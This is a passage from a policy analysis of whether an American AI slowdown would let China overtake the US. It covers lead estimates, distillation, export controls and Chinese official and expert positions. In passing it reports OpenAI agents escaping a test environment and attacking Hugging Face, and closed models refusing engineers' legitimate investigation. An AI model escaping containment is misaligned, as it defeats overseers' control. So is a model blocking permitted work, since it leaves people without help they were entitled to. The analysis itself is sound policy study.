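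Stanford's figure looks like near-parity, and the Index says the gap "has effectively closed". China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a similar figure, around 3%, in October. But a percentage difference in score does not convert into months of lead. The 2025 edition of the Index took its comparison from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and users who ask easy questions may not notice which model is stronger.

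Even on a single index, the estimated lag in months depends on the method. Epoch AI's four-month lag for open-weight models corresponds to eight points on its index. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived in September 2024, and at that rate eight points would take almost seven months. The two figures probably differ because American progress comes in jumps, so counting from actual release dates gives a different answer from counting along the trend.

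Most of these figures are also backward-looking. They measure how long ago the United States had a model as good as China's best, but someone planning a pause needs to know how long China would take to match the best existing American model. From the trends on Epoch's index, scaling01 projected that Chinese labs would match Claude Mythos Preview between late December 2026 and early March 2027, about 9 to 11 months after its release. On that projection, if American developers had stopped on the day Moonshot announced K3, China would have caught up in five to eight months.

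All of these estimates come from tests of publicly announced models. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview six weeks before the public heard of it, and scaling01 suspects that American labs were holding back their strongest models in July. If so, the American lead was longer than the published estimates.

### What a lead buys

Suppose the lead is eight months, as CAISI estimated, and that each country normally makes one month of progress per month. If American developers drop to half speed while China keeps its pace, the gap closes by half a month every month, and China catches up in 16 months. By then the Americans have given up eight months of progress, the size of their lead. A complete halt would use up the same lead in eight months. In this simple case Amodei's rule is right, however the Americans spread out the slowdown.

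Suppose that a third of Chinese progress depends on copying or learning from American models. If the Americans go at half speed, so does that third, and China makes five sixths of a month of progress each month. The gap then closes by only a third of a month each month. China needs 24 months to catch up, and the Americans can give up 12 months of progress before losing their lead.

More generally, let L be the American lead in months, s the speed of American progress as a fraction of normal, and d the share of Chinese progress that depends on American progress. China catches up after L / [(1 − d)(1 − s)] months, and the Americans can give up L / (1 − d) months of progress before then. Amodei's rule is the case where d is zero. The table adds a hypothetical case in which chip controls cut China's speed by a quarter.

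| American developers | Chinese developers | Months to catch up, 8-month lead | Months to catch up, 4-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half speed | Normal speed | 16 | 8 |
| Half speed | A third of progress depends on the US | 24 | 12 |
| Half speed | Controls cut speed by a quarter | 32 | 16 |
| Full halt | Normal speed | 8 | 4 |
| Full halt | A third of progress depends on the US | 12 | 6 |

The difference between the last two columns matters as much as anything in the rows. People who trust CAISI's figure and people who trust Epoch's recent figure for open-weight models will disagree by a factor of two about how much the United States can safely slow down.

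But the dependent share probably would not stay fixed. During an American pause, Chinese labs could keep learning from existing American models, so copying would slow only as they caught up. China might therefore catch up almost as fast as if it were independent, but then find it harder to pull ahead with nobody to copy. This makes a long Chinese lead less likely but does little to prevent a tie.

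Anthropic thinks a near tie is dangerous in itself, which implies that the Americans should not use up their whole lead. If they want to keep three months of an eight-month lead, they can give up five. At half speed, with China's pace unaffected, they would use up those five months in ten months, while the full lead would last 16.

Amodei hopes a slowdown would allow an extra year or two of work on alignment. An eight-month lead would let the United States forgo eight months of progress before China caught up, or a year if a third of Chinese progress depends on the United States. On the same assumption, two years would require a 16-month lead. That is longer than any gap Epoch has recorded since 2023, but within the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic thinks the US and its allies could lock in by 2028 if they act now. In Anthropic's hopeful scenario for 2028, however, the lead is still growing,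 and the United States cannot both keep that lead and use it to slow down.

The arithmetic also gives a reason to reject the weaker version of the premise, that a pause without China would do no good. If every leading American developer stopped, nobody would build anything beyond today's frontier until Chinese labs reached it. Someone who worries mainly about AI that humans cannot control should count those months as a gain, even though the danger would return once Chinese labs caught up.

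### How much Chinese labs depend on American models

Some of the people who warn that China would overtake a slower United States also say that Chinese labs advance mainly by copying American models. In *America First*, mtslive points out that these two claims are in tension. If Chinese progress follows American progress, slowing the publicly available American models might slow both countries without a treaty. mtslive describes this as speculation without much data behind it, and calls for someone to measure how much of each foreign release comes from public American models. The one-third figure in the example above is also an assumption.

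Chinese labs use American models in training. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026). In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them, and built 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model. They warned that relying too heavily on distillation would leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

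The alleged scale is now far larger. SCSP, an American think tank concerned with technological competition, reports in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* that Anthropic attributes at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 49,000 fraudulent accounts, to four Chinese companies. One of the four, MiniMax, reportedly redirected almost half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release. SCSP notes that nobody has independently verified these counts. They also don't measure how much the exchanges improved the companies' models.

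People with inside knowledge disagree about how much distillation has narrowed the gap between American and Chinese models. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Chinese labs' scores on the Artificial Analysis index have risen faster than American ones since roughly the autumn of 2025. This may be a sign of copying, but scaling01 lists several other explanations, including that catching up is easier than leading and that labs can deliberately train for the skills the index tests.

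More direct evidence comes from Z.AI, a Beijing developer that had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November 2026 and missed the date. One person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on American companies' better safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This suggests that at least some of Z.AI's progress depends on distillation. In the same week, however, the company released GLM-5.4, built on an older and much smaller model, and said that a new design let it match models around three or four times its size. If that is true, Z.AI can make substantial progress by its own methods.

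Published research is a third channel, and American and Chinese labs both borrow through it. According to mtslive, Chinese labs pioneered several techniques that are now central to American models. China produced 41% of top AI papers, according to Caixin Global's (2026) digest of the Stanford AI Index. An American pause would deprive Chinese labs of some ideas, but they would still have their own, and American labs would presumably keep reading Chinese papers.

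### Chips and export controls

Chinese labs also depend on American chips, and US policy affects their access to those chips more than the pace of US research does. American export controls restrict China's access to the most advanced AI chips and to the equipment for making them. Anthropic's paper cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

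Export controls are meant to slow China's AI development. If they do, the American lead lasts longer, and American companies can use the extra months to work on safety. Amodei argued in January 2026 that China was several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity and that the critical period for AI would probably fall within those years, so there was "no reason to give a giant boost to their AI industry" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026).

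Chinese labs have partly got round the controls. Anthropic's paper cites reports of smuggled chips and of Alibaba and ByteDance training their main models in data centres in Southeast Asia. The overseas training was possible because the law covered chip sales but not remote use. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close that gap by requiring licences. According to The Business Times, Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

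Taken literally, that would halve Moonshot's speed. If every Chinese lab slowed as much, the United States could work at half speed and keep its whole lead indefinitely. But a lab that releases half as often may improve its models more with each release, and Moonshot's forecast assumes a complete cut-off. Other companies report milder effects. Tencent has delayed its next model, and Alibaba expects its cloud business to grow more slowly until 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). A headline on *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible gap at up to nine months, only a little above CAISI's figure from May.

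The controls make it harder to ask China for cooperation. In the September essay that proposed global coordination, Amodei also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment and to crack down on remote access to data centres. China's commerce ministry gave a hostile reply, Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. The November rule also came into force at an awkward time, on the second day of the Shenzhen summit where Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet.

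Export controls on chips give the United States extra time by keeping China behind. A joint pause would hold China there, so the better the controls work, the less China would gain from a pause. The United States could offer to relax the controls in exchange for a pause, which might make the deal attractive. But if China took the chips and then broke the agreement, the United States would have lost the extra time the controls had given it.

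Anthropic, by contrast, argues that talks with China on safety have the best prospects when the American lead is large, because the lead gives Washington leverage. The evidence for this is thin. At a meeting in Chengdu in July 2026, with controls already in place, US officials complained to Chinese regulators about distillation. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese side was open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. This was a single meeting on a subject other than safety, so it is only slight evidence against Anthropic's argument.

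### What it would mean for China to lead

Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he objects that Amodei treats "a Chinese lead" as if its meaning and consequences were obvious. One country might have the best model for mathematics while the other has AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. The Stanford figures in Caixin's digest show such a split, with the United States ahead in top models and private investment and China ahead in publications and robots. Drones also need minerals, factories, energy and trained engineers, which a higher benchmark score does not provide. Bauschard thinks a lead matters when it changes what one side can do to the other, for example by giving one side a cyberweapon that the other cannot detect or repair.

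In its paper, Anthropic defines leading on four fronts: the intelligence of the models, their adoption at home, their distribution abroad, and political stability during the economic change. It ranks intelligence first, because better models drive adoption and speed up research on chips, biotechnology and materials. But it concedes that China could overcome a deficit in intelligence by adopting AI faster and selling it more cheaply. If that is right, a Chinese lead in models is neither necessary nor sufficient for the outcome Anthropic fears. A pause in training frontier models would also leave the United States free to build drones, defend its networks and put existing models to work, so it would do less harm than the word "lead" suggests.

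Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI may escape human control while imagining that China's AI would obey Beijing. This is a little unfair, because the passage Bauschard quotes covers both the risk that Chinese projects lose control of their AI and the risk that they keep control and use it for conquest. The real disagreement is over whether American developers are less likely than Chinese ones to lose control. Weak safeguards and sparse published testing in China suggest that they are. But the swarm of agents that alarmed Amodei came from OpenAI, and he says that less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Chinese labs may have had similar incidents without reporting them.

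If American labs are only somewhat safer than Chinese ones, much of the case against pausing rests on the military danger. A pause could also make Chinese systems safer. If American researchers used the time to find better ways of aligning models and published them, Chinese labs could adopt those methods before reaching the frontier.

Finally, a large American lead may be dangerous in itself. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, which warned that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American AI effort before the advantage became permanent. Anthropic predicts that an overwhelming lead would deter aggression and that a neck-and-neck race would be destabilising. Both views are guesses about how Chinese leaders would react to a situation that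 has not yet arisen. If Bauschard is right to worry, letting the lead shrink during a pause would make an attack less likely, a benefit that Amodei's rule leaves out. Tightening the chip controls during the pause would remove much of that benefit by keeping the lead wide.

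## What the Chinese government has said and done

The size of the American lead matters to the objection only if China would keep building during a Western pause or refuse to join a common one. The public evidence on both points comes mostly from the Chinese state's statements and rules, and these sources differ in authority. Speeches by Xi Jinping and official accounts of his meetings carry the most weight, because lower officials take their wording from them. Ministries come next, followed by the Communist Party's journals, state newspapers, and finally the academics and analysts those newspapers quote.

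Six of the articles discussed below quote the same speech, which Xi gave in July 2026, so together they are closer to one piece of evidence than to six. They are still useful for what they add to the speech, because someone who explains Xi's words in a journal that the Party controls has probably stayed within what editors think the leadership will accept.

### Development as the stated priority

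In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The council also wanted basic AI laws and some capacity to assess and control safety risks by 2025. So from early on, officials have treated development as the goal and safety as a condition of reaching it.

The current five-year plan (2026–2030) keeps that order. Its outline, quoted in Yang Jianlei's *What We Need More as AI Grows Stronger* (2026), calls for deepening "AI+", the programme for using AI throughout the economy and government. Local governments offer AI businesses funding and cheaper rent, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026).

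Yang, one of three scholars writing on the subject in the Party magazine *Hongqi Wengao*, argues that panic about machines replacing people is confused and could lead China into strategic misjudgment. Yang sees AI as a tool with no will of its own. Yang lists China's advantages, including abundant electricity and a complete industrial base, but admits that the country still depends on others for high-end training chips. Yang also says that outside pressure has often spurred innovation. A government that reasoned this way would see a Western pause as a chance to catch up.

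Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, which his premier, Li Qiang, had done the year before. DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' reactions from a Stanford University project, interprets Xi's decision to speak as a sign of the government's focus on AI. Ng and Chan (2026), in *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*, report that he called for a "symphony of global cooperation". The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *MFA Regular Press Conference* (2026) reports that Xi made four observations about global AI governance. The first was about openness and innovation-driven development. In the second, about risk, he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency responses to keep AI under human control at all times. He compared AI to a *qianlima*, the legendary horse that can run a thousand miles in a day, and said that it should run both fast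 and steadily.

Two days later the commentator for the website of *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal, explained the image as meaning that stability without speed is stagnation and speed without stability is recklessness. Chen Bailiang and Li Minrong (2026) went further in *Let the Thousand-Mile Horse of AI Run Fast and Steadily*, published in People's Daily, the Party's newspaper. They described AI as increasingly a "winner takes all" field in which whoever builds an ecosystem first locks others in, so a country one step behind may end up merely reacting. They argued that China should therefore try to seize the high ground at the frontier while also improving its measures against loss of control.

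These are the most authoritative grounds for predicting that China would keep building if the West paused, because a pause counts as stagnation under the commentator's definition. Xi's formula is more compatible with pacing, in which development continues while safeguards catch up, but neither article uses it to argue for going slower.

Two other authors rejected a halt more directly. In *Building a Just and Reasonable Global AI Governance System*, published in Beijing Daily, Yang Zekun (2026), a researcher at Renmin University, wrote that governing AI must never mean holding the technology back. Yang described China as opposed both to letting AI grow wild and to excessive restriction, which he compared, using a Chinese idiom, to giving up food for fear of choking. In *Who Takes the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?*, Zhong Yan (2026) discussed the July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped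 a test environment. Zhong took the danger seriously, citing Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI escapes human control entirely, but wrote that the answer was "never" to refuse to develop and use AI. Zhong wanted governance to progress faster during development and urged the world's leading AI companies to do their research prudently.

China's 2023 measures on generative AI require companies to pass a security assessment and register before they offer services such as chatbots to the general public, but they exempt research and development that never reaches the public. A pause would have to restrict the development that these rules exempt. The American intervention of June 2026 also did not restrict development, so the Chinese rules don't show that Beijing is unusually unwilling to restrain its laboratories.

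### The Foreign Ministry's reply to the slowdown calls

Amodei published his essay on pacing on Saturday 12 September 2026. At the Foreign Ministry's regular briefing the following Monday, a reporter said that Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk had called on companies to slow frontier development, and that Amodei had also said a Chinese lead would put American national security at risk. The reporter asked the spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, for the ministry's view.

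Guo answered that "the development of AI bears on the well-being of all humanity" and that all parties should promote it openly and inclusively. He added that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance and benefit no one. Xinhua, the state news agency, published his full two-sentence answer in Chinese and the official English wording in *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026).

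Guo did not mention a pause or a slowdown, and the translation makes the answer sound more like a reply to the slowdown calls than it does in Chinese. The phrase Xinhua translated as "fear-mongering" literally means "spreading all kinds of threat narratives". After a question about China as a threat, the Chinese phrase reads naturally as a complaint about that accusation, whereas "fear-mongering" sounds like criticism of people who are afraid of AI. Xinhua's English report also left out the part of the question about China. But the Chinese headline refers to "AI threat narratives", which could cover both the accusation against China and fears of AI, and Guo may have meant both.

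News organisations described this short answer differently. Associated Press' *China rejects Anthropic CEO’s call to curb its AI development* (2026) is close to what happened. Its reporters wrote that the ministry had hit back at Amodei's call for the United States to curb China's AI, which he made while arguing for a global slowdown. The headline of ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) is also about the curbs. The headline of The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) is about the slowdown, but the article describes the ministry's answer as a response to Amodei's request for continued chip restrictions.

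The Russian technology site iXBT strayed furthest from the ministry's reply. It reported in its headline that China's government had rejected the calls to slow AI, and wrote in the line below that, according to the ministry, Beijing saw "no reason for a pause". Those words do not appear in the reply. The site also dated the briefing to 16 September, two days after it took place.

Still, journalists who connected the reply to the slowdown had some official encouragement, because Global Times, a state-run newspaper, presented Guo's words as a response to the "slow down" narrative. This suggests that the ministry disliked the calls for a slowdown. Concluding that China would refuse to take part in a joint pause goes much further, and nobody had asked about one. Trump and Xi were also due to discuss AI ten days later, which gave a spokesperson good reason to avoid ruling out any topic.

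### The calls as containment

State media were much blunter than the ministry. The day before Guo spoke, a Global Times editorial quoted by the Associated Press called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, "packed with containment provisions targeting China". The same newspaper later published *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), in which experts said that the Americans who wanted to slow down and those who refused a moratorium shared the aim of holding China back.

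Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told Qi that American companies were calling for a slowdown because Chinese models were catching up. "No company will actually slow down," he predicted, because each wanted the others to slow down while it kept going. This is the participation objection applied to the Americans. If officials in both capitals think this way, neither government will come close to the two-thirds confidence that pausing required in the assurance game described earlier.

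Ma's forecast was partly wrong, since Anthropic later delayed a training run by at least six weeks. But the delay was short enough that he could reasonably call it a gesture.

The containment reading also has a basis in Amodei's text. He wanted to keep "democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible", as quoted in The News International, and in the same essay he called for tighter chip controls. Some analysts already regard the existing controls as a form of pacing that the United States has forced on China alone. To Beijing, the proposal looked like a plan to slow China first, through American policy, and consult it afterwards. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia said that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies, because it sees AI as a "core sovereignty capability". Su does not speak for either government, and the remark is little evidence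 of how China would respond to a pause that the two governments designed together.

A column in Beijing Youth Daily gave a different reason to ignore the calls. Yu Yongjie (2026), in *The Ones to Fear Most Are Those Holding the "Deadly Weapon"*, argued that Westerners fear AI because private companies control it and can buy political influence, and that the Chinese are calmer because they expect the state to correct any force that harms society's basic welfare. Yu did not dismiss the Western anxiety as groundless, but wrote that it would not stop technology. A newspaper column has little authority, but if China's leaders hold this view, it is a harder obstacle than suspicion of American motives. Fairer terms might answer a fear of containment, but they would not persuade a government that believes its political system already makes AI safe.

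### What officials have acknowledged about the danger

The evidence that China might participate predates the September argument and has become more specific. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites several of the main documents. MIRI is an American nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, so it has a reason to look for favourable evidence, but the documents are public.

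In October 2023 China published a Global AI Governance Initiative, which called for AI to remain under human control. The following month, at a summit in Britain, China signed the Bletchley Declaration with the United States and more than two dozen other governments. The signatories recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and agreed to cooperate on understanding the risks, but they did not agree to any limits. China's signature shows that it would join the United States in a statement about extreme risk when the statement required no concessions.

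In 2025 the Chinese government paid more attention to both the economic potential of AI and its dangers. That February, at a summit in Paris, US Vice President JD Vance accused authoritarian governments of using AI to control their citizens. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that China was working hard to advance AI and took its safety seriously, Global Times reported. The same month, a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that since the release of DeepSeek's R1 model, Beijing had increasingly treated AI as an engine of economic growth, while also talking more concretely about catastrophic risks from frontier AI and the need for international coordination. The government also included AI incidents in the national emergency plan it revised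 that year, so officials are expected to prepare for them.

Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun told reporters in July 2025 that the Shanghai conference had adopted an action plan for global AI governance and that China had proposed a world AI cooperation organisation (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on July 29, 2025*, 2025). China founded the organisation in Shanghai in 2026. Chinese writers present it mainly as a way for developing countries to share in AI and its governance, so it would be an odd place to negotiate a halt between the two countries that lead the field.

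China published the third edition of its AI safety governance framework within about a week of Guo's reply to Amodei. The new edition covers risks from autonomous agents, cyber threats from frontier models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. Amodei had given recursive self-improvement as his main reason for slowing down. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia, told The Guardian that there was "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei and the Chinese government.

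The first two editions of the framework were guidance without legal force, so companies did not have to act on the dangers they named. But regulators are tightening the rules on agents. Meng Fanzhe (2026) reported in the People's Daily article *Mastering the Thousand-Mile Horse of AI* that the authorities had ordered a mandatory national standard on basic security for AI agents. He discussed it alongside the OpenAI incident, which he took as proof that governance had fallen behind the technology. The head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, also wrote an article calling for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI risks.

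In *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance*, published in Qiushi on 16 November, Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. Qing warned that in an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect, and might even threaten human survival. The article added that such risks cross borders quickly and that no country can handle them alone. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

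The passage is only one sentence in a long article, at the end of a paragraph that also covers deepfakes, attacks on power grids and autonomous weapons. Some Chinese readers understand the phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of progress, and some readers may treat the article as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy. As jacquesthibs points out, Qing Yuan does not call for slowing down. Qing Yuan also blames "individual countries" for repeated export controls and for exclusive clubs that bypass the United Nations, and argues that these have eroded trust between the major powers and stalled cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment.

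Official descriptions of AI risk have become more alarming, but the proposed measures have changed little. Xi has gone no further than calling for human control. Two weeks after the Qiushi article, People's Daily published *Speed Up Building a Safe and Controllable AI Development System* (Zhang Hongshi, 2026), which described what that control should involve. Zhang, who heads a provincial academy of social sciences, proposed closer monitoring and audit trails for high-risk systems, with humans ready to take over. He also wanted more international cooperation on testing and emergency response, provided that it protected China's security and development interests.

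Yet the diagnosis has shifted quickly. Yang Jianlei's description of AI as a mere tool and Qing Yuan's warning about human survival appeared only five months apart, in two magazines from *Qiushi*'s publisher. The difference may reflect a debate inside the Party press rather than a change of mind. Either way, Beijing now permits claims about AI that would have been surprising there two years earlier.

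### Two accounts of the same talks

The United States and China held their first official meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. It produced no joint commitment, and each side complained about the other in its account of the meeting. In Lima that November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments recorded the agreement.

Talks resumed under Trump. After his visit to China in May 2026, Guo said that the two presidents had agreed to start a government-to-government dialogue on AI, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. In June another spokesperson, Mao Ning, said that AI was a challenge for humanity to face together and should not become an arena of confrontation (Xinhua, *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation*, 2026).

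After Xi visited Washington in September, the White House published a fact sheet, which Berkowitz (2026) describes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The White House said the two countries would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and open a channel for reporting serious incidents. It also said both sides would call AI "super intelligence". Trump prefers this name for AI in general, so it does not imply AI far beyond human ability.

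Three days later, Guo called the agreement the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", rather than using Trump's name for it, and said that it should rest on "respect, fairness and reciprocity" (Anadolu Agency, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026). He also wanted the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI. The American position was nearly the opposite. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

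The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said the next day that they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", and Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. China's published record of the meeting is short and adds little detail, according to jacquesthibs. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) quotes the Chinese account's call for AI to stay "always under human control". Neither government mentioned the military agreement in a written statement after the talks, Voice of America reported.

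| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Officials in Geneva, May 2024 | Raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China | Objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI |
| Biden and Xi in Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Trump and Xi in Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for incidents, with no drift towards global governance | An "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", with the United Nations at the centre of global governance |
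| Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, November 2026 | "Joint guardrails", and humans involved in military decisions | AI "always under human control" |

Both governments published the sentence they agreed on in Lima in 2024, but there was no written military agreement in 2026. This suggests that the Shenzhen understanding was looser than Bessent made it sound, or that China did not want to be held to his version of it. China's phrase about human control had already appeared in the 2023 initiative and in Xi's July speech, so its use in Shenzhen was not a concession to Trump.

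The incident channel is more concrete, but the two sides have not said what counts as an incident or what each would have to report. Bessent has suggested that later talks could cover how to respond to uncontrollable autonomous agents and to groups outside government control gaining cyber and biological weapons capabilities. An agreement on any of these would be modest, but it would require the two governments to share a description of a dangerous capability, which they would also need before they could agree on where to stop AI development.

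### Following, signing and complying

If the United States paused without conditions, China would very probably keep building. The government's plans treat AI as a source of growth, and the Party press treats falling behind as a danger and American calls for restraint as a manoeuvre. China's dependence on foreign chips would give it another reason to use the time. But the government also lists recursive self-improvement as a risk and is preparing binding rules for agents, so it could restrict some of the most dangerous work for its own reasons and on its own schedule. This is roughly what Amodei means when he predicts that China will slow itself "a bit".

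Whether China would sign a joint agreement is much less clear, because different speakers imply different payoffs. Chen and Li's "winner takes all" implies that racing alone would be worth more to China than a shared pause, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Qing Yuan's warning that the danger could threaten everyone and that no country can manage it alone fits the assurance game better. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, cited by iXBT, described another outlook in February, writing that Americans see a race with a single winner, while Beijing assumes that even if the United States gets there first, Chinese industry will soon catch up, as it did with electric cars and smartphones.

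If Chinese leaders accepted Chan's account, they would see less value in racing alone, since rivals could erase their lead, and they would be less afraid of falling behind under an agreement. But they might also see less need for an agreement, because they would have little reason to give up growth to avoid a race that they don't think anyone can win for good. Chinese scientists and companies, whose views may influence the leadership, are divided.

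The commitments China has signed or accepted are consistent with any of these outlooks, because none has required it to give up much. Judging by this record, China would probably sign agreements on reporting incidents and on keeping humans in control, and perhaps on shared methods of testing. It would probably refuse a freeze that left American chip controls in place, because its officials and Party writers have consistently objected to them, from Geneva in 2024 to *Qiushi* in 2026. The American rule on overseas data centres, which took effect in November, must have strengthened that objection. Nothing in the record shows how China would respond to an offer that included relief from the controls.

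Official statements are almost useless as evidence of whether China would comply with a pause, since a government that planned to cheat would make the same ones. The government's powers over companies are better evidence. China has kept a register of algorithms since 2022. Su argues that China's central authority over infrastructure and commercial activity may leave it better placed than the United States to respond to an AI disaster, though Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace thinks neither government is ready for a real loss of control. Beijing could probably make most Chinese laboratories stop if it wanted to. Chinese regulations don't settle whether it would want to after signing an agreement, or whether outsiders could tell if the laboratories had stopped.

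The Chinese government's support for open models would complicate its compliance with a pause, even if it acted in good faith. Meng praises open models as a safety measure, arguing that risks are easier to find when more people can inspect the code. He cites engineers at Hugging Face, the platform that OpenAI's agents attacked, who finished their investigation with a Chinese open model after safeguards on several closed models blocked the work. But nobody can recall a model's weights after publication, so even if China agreed to stop training frontier models, other people could keep improving the ones that Chinese companies had already released.

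### Has anyone offered Beijing a joint pause on equal terms?

No such offer appears in either government's published accounts of their talks up to early December 2026, which describe dialogue, incident reporting and unspecified guardrails. The American government was unlikely to make one, since Trump says that "whoever wins AI, wins" and his science adviser rejects global governance of the technology. Stan reports that the United States has also asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI.

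The proposals that have reached China came from people who had no authority to commit the United States to an agreement. Campaigners have asked for a treaty, and Amodei has accepted a global pause in principle. His September plan put agreement among democracies first and kept the chip controls. A Chinese official could reject that plan without having any view on one with equal terms for both countries.

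Equality would be hard to define. If both countries stopped on the same day, the United States would keep its lead, perhaps indefinitely, which is close to what Chinese commentators already call containment. If both stopped at the same level of capability, American laboratories would have to wait about eight months, by CAISI's estimate, for Chinese ones to catch up, and American politicians would find that very hard to accept. A limit somewhat above today's best models would let both countries continue for a while, and the Americans would reach it first.

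China has not publicly proposed a joint pause. Its 2023 initiative and 2025 action plan are about governance, access and development. Its officials have had several chances to suggest a pause in meetings with American presidents, but neither side has reported that they did. A Chinese leadership that urgently wanted a pause would probably have raised the idea in public by now, if only to embarrass Washington, so its silence is some evidence that it does not urgently want one. But the American government has not proposed a pause either, and few people conclude from this that the United States could never agree to one.

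## What Chinese scientists, companies and the public think

The Chinese government has not said how it would respond to an offer of a joint pause, so forecasting its response also requires looking at the scientists who advise it, the companies that would have to stop work, and the public, which might object. Western commentators often quote someone from one of these groups as if that person spoke for all of China. Thompson (2026) interviewed a dozen specialists for *How China Thinks About AI* because people in the American AI industry kept telling him they were not China experts and then defending a strategy that depended on a forecast about China.

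### The Hong Kong forum

On 30 November 2026, Amodei published his second pacing essay and Altman published one of his own. Altman wrote that OpenAI had also slowed its internal work, "at a real competitive cost". *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three senior Chinese advisers responded two days later at the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum, which the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology held with Tsinghua University and the National University of Singapore.

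Gao Wen directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy. "Development is paramount," he said, and he opposed restricting it "simply because of one concern or another". He would restrict only systems that can go beyond their original design or rewrite their own goals.

The exception matters more than the slogan for the question of a pause. Amodei's main fear is recursive self-improvement, which could produce the kind of systems Gao would restrict. They disagree about when to act. Gao would restrict a system that has a dangerous property, while Amodei would make every frontier developer wait before using a new model to build the next one, even if no one had found a danger in it.

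Xue Lan, who heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and moderated the panel, warned that the companies building the leading models may not know in advance when a model will exceed the limits they have set for it. He may not have meant this as a reply to Gao, but if he is right, a rule like Gao's could take effect too late, because nobody would know that it applied until the system had already crossed the line.

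Gong Ke, who runs a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace of AI development, rather than powerful people with vested interests. He compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with innovation. That comparison supports more restraint than he suggested. Regulators must certify a new type of airliner before it carries passengers, and they sometimes ground whole fleets after accidents. China grounded Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2019, before the United States did. Aviation regulators do not leave the pace to the market, and Amodei has proposed a similar role for an American body that could block unsafe jumps in AI capability.

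Gong also called for mandatory incident reporting. He wanted China and the United States to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents each must report. The incident channel that the two governments announced in September lacks these details. Kanchwala (2026) adds in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* that Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng do not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen.

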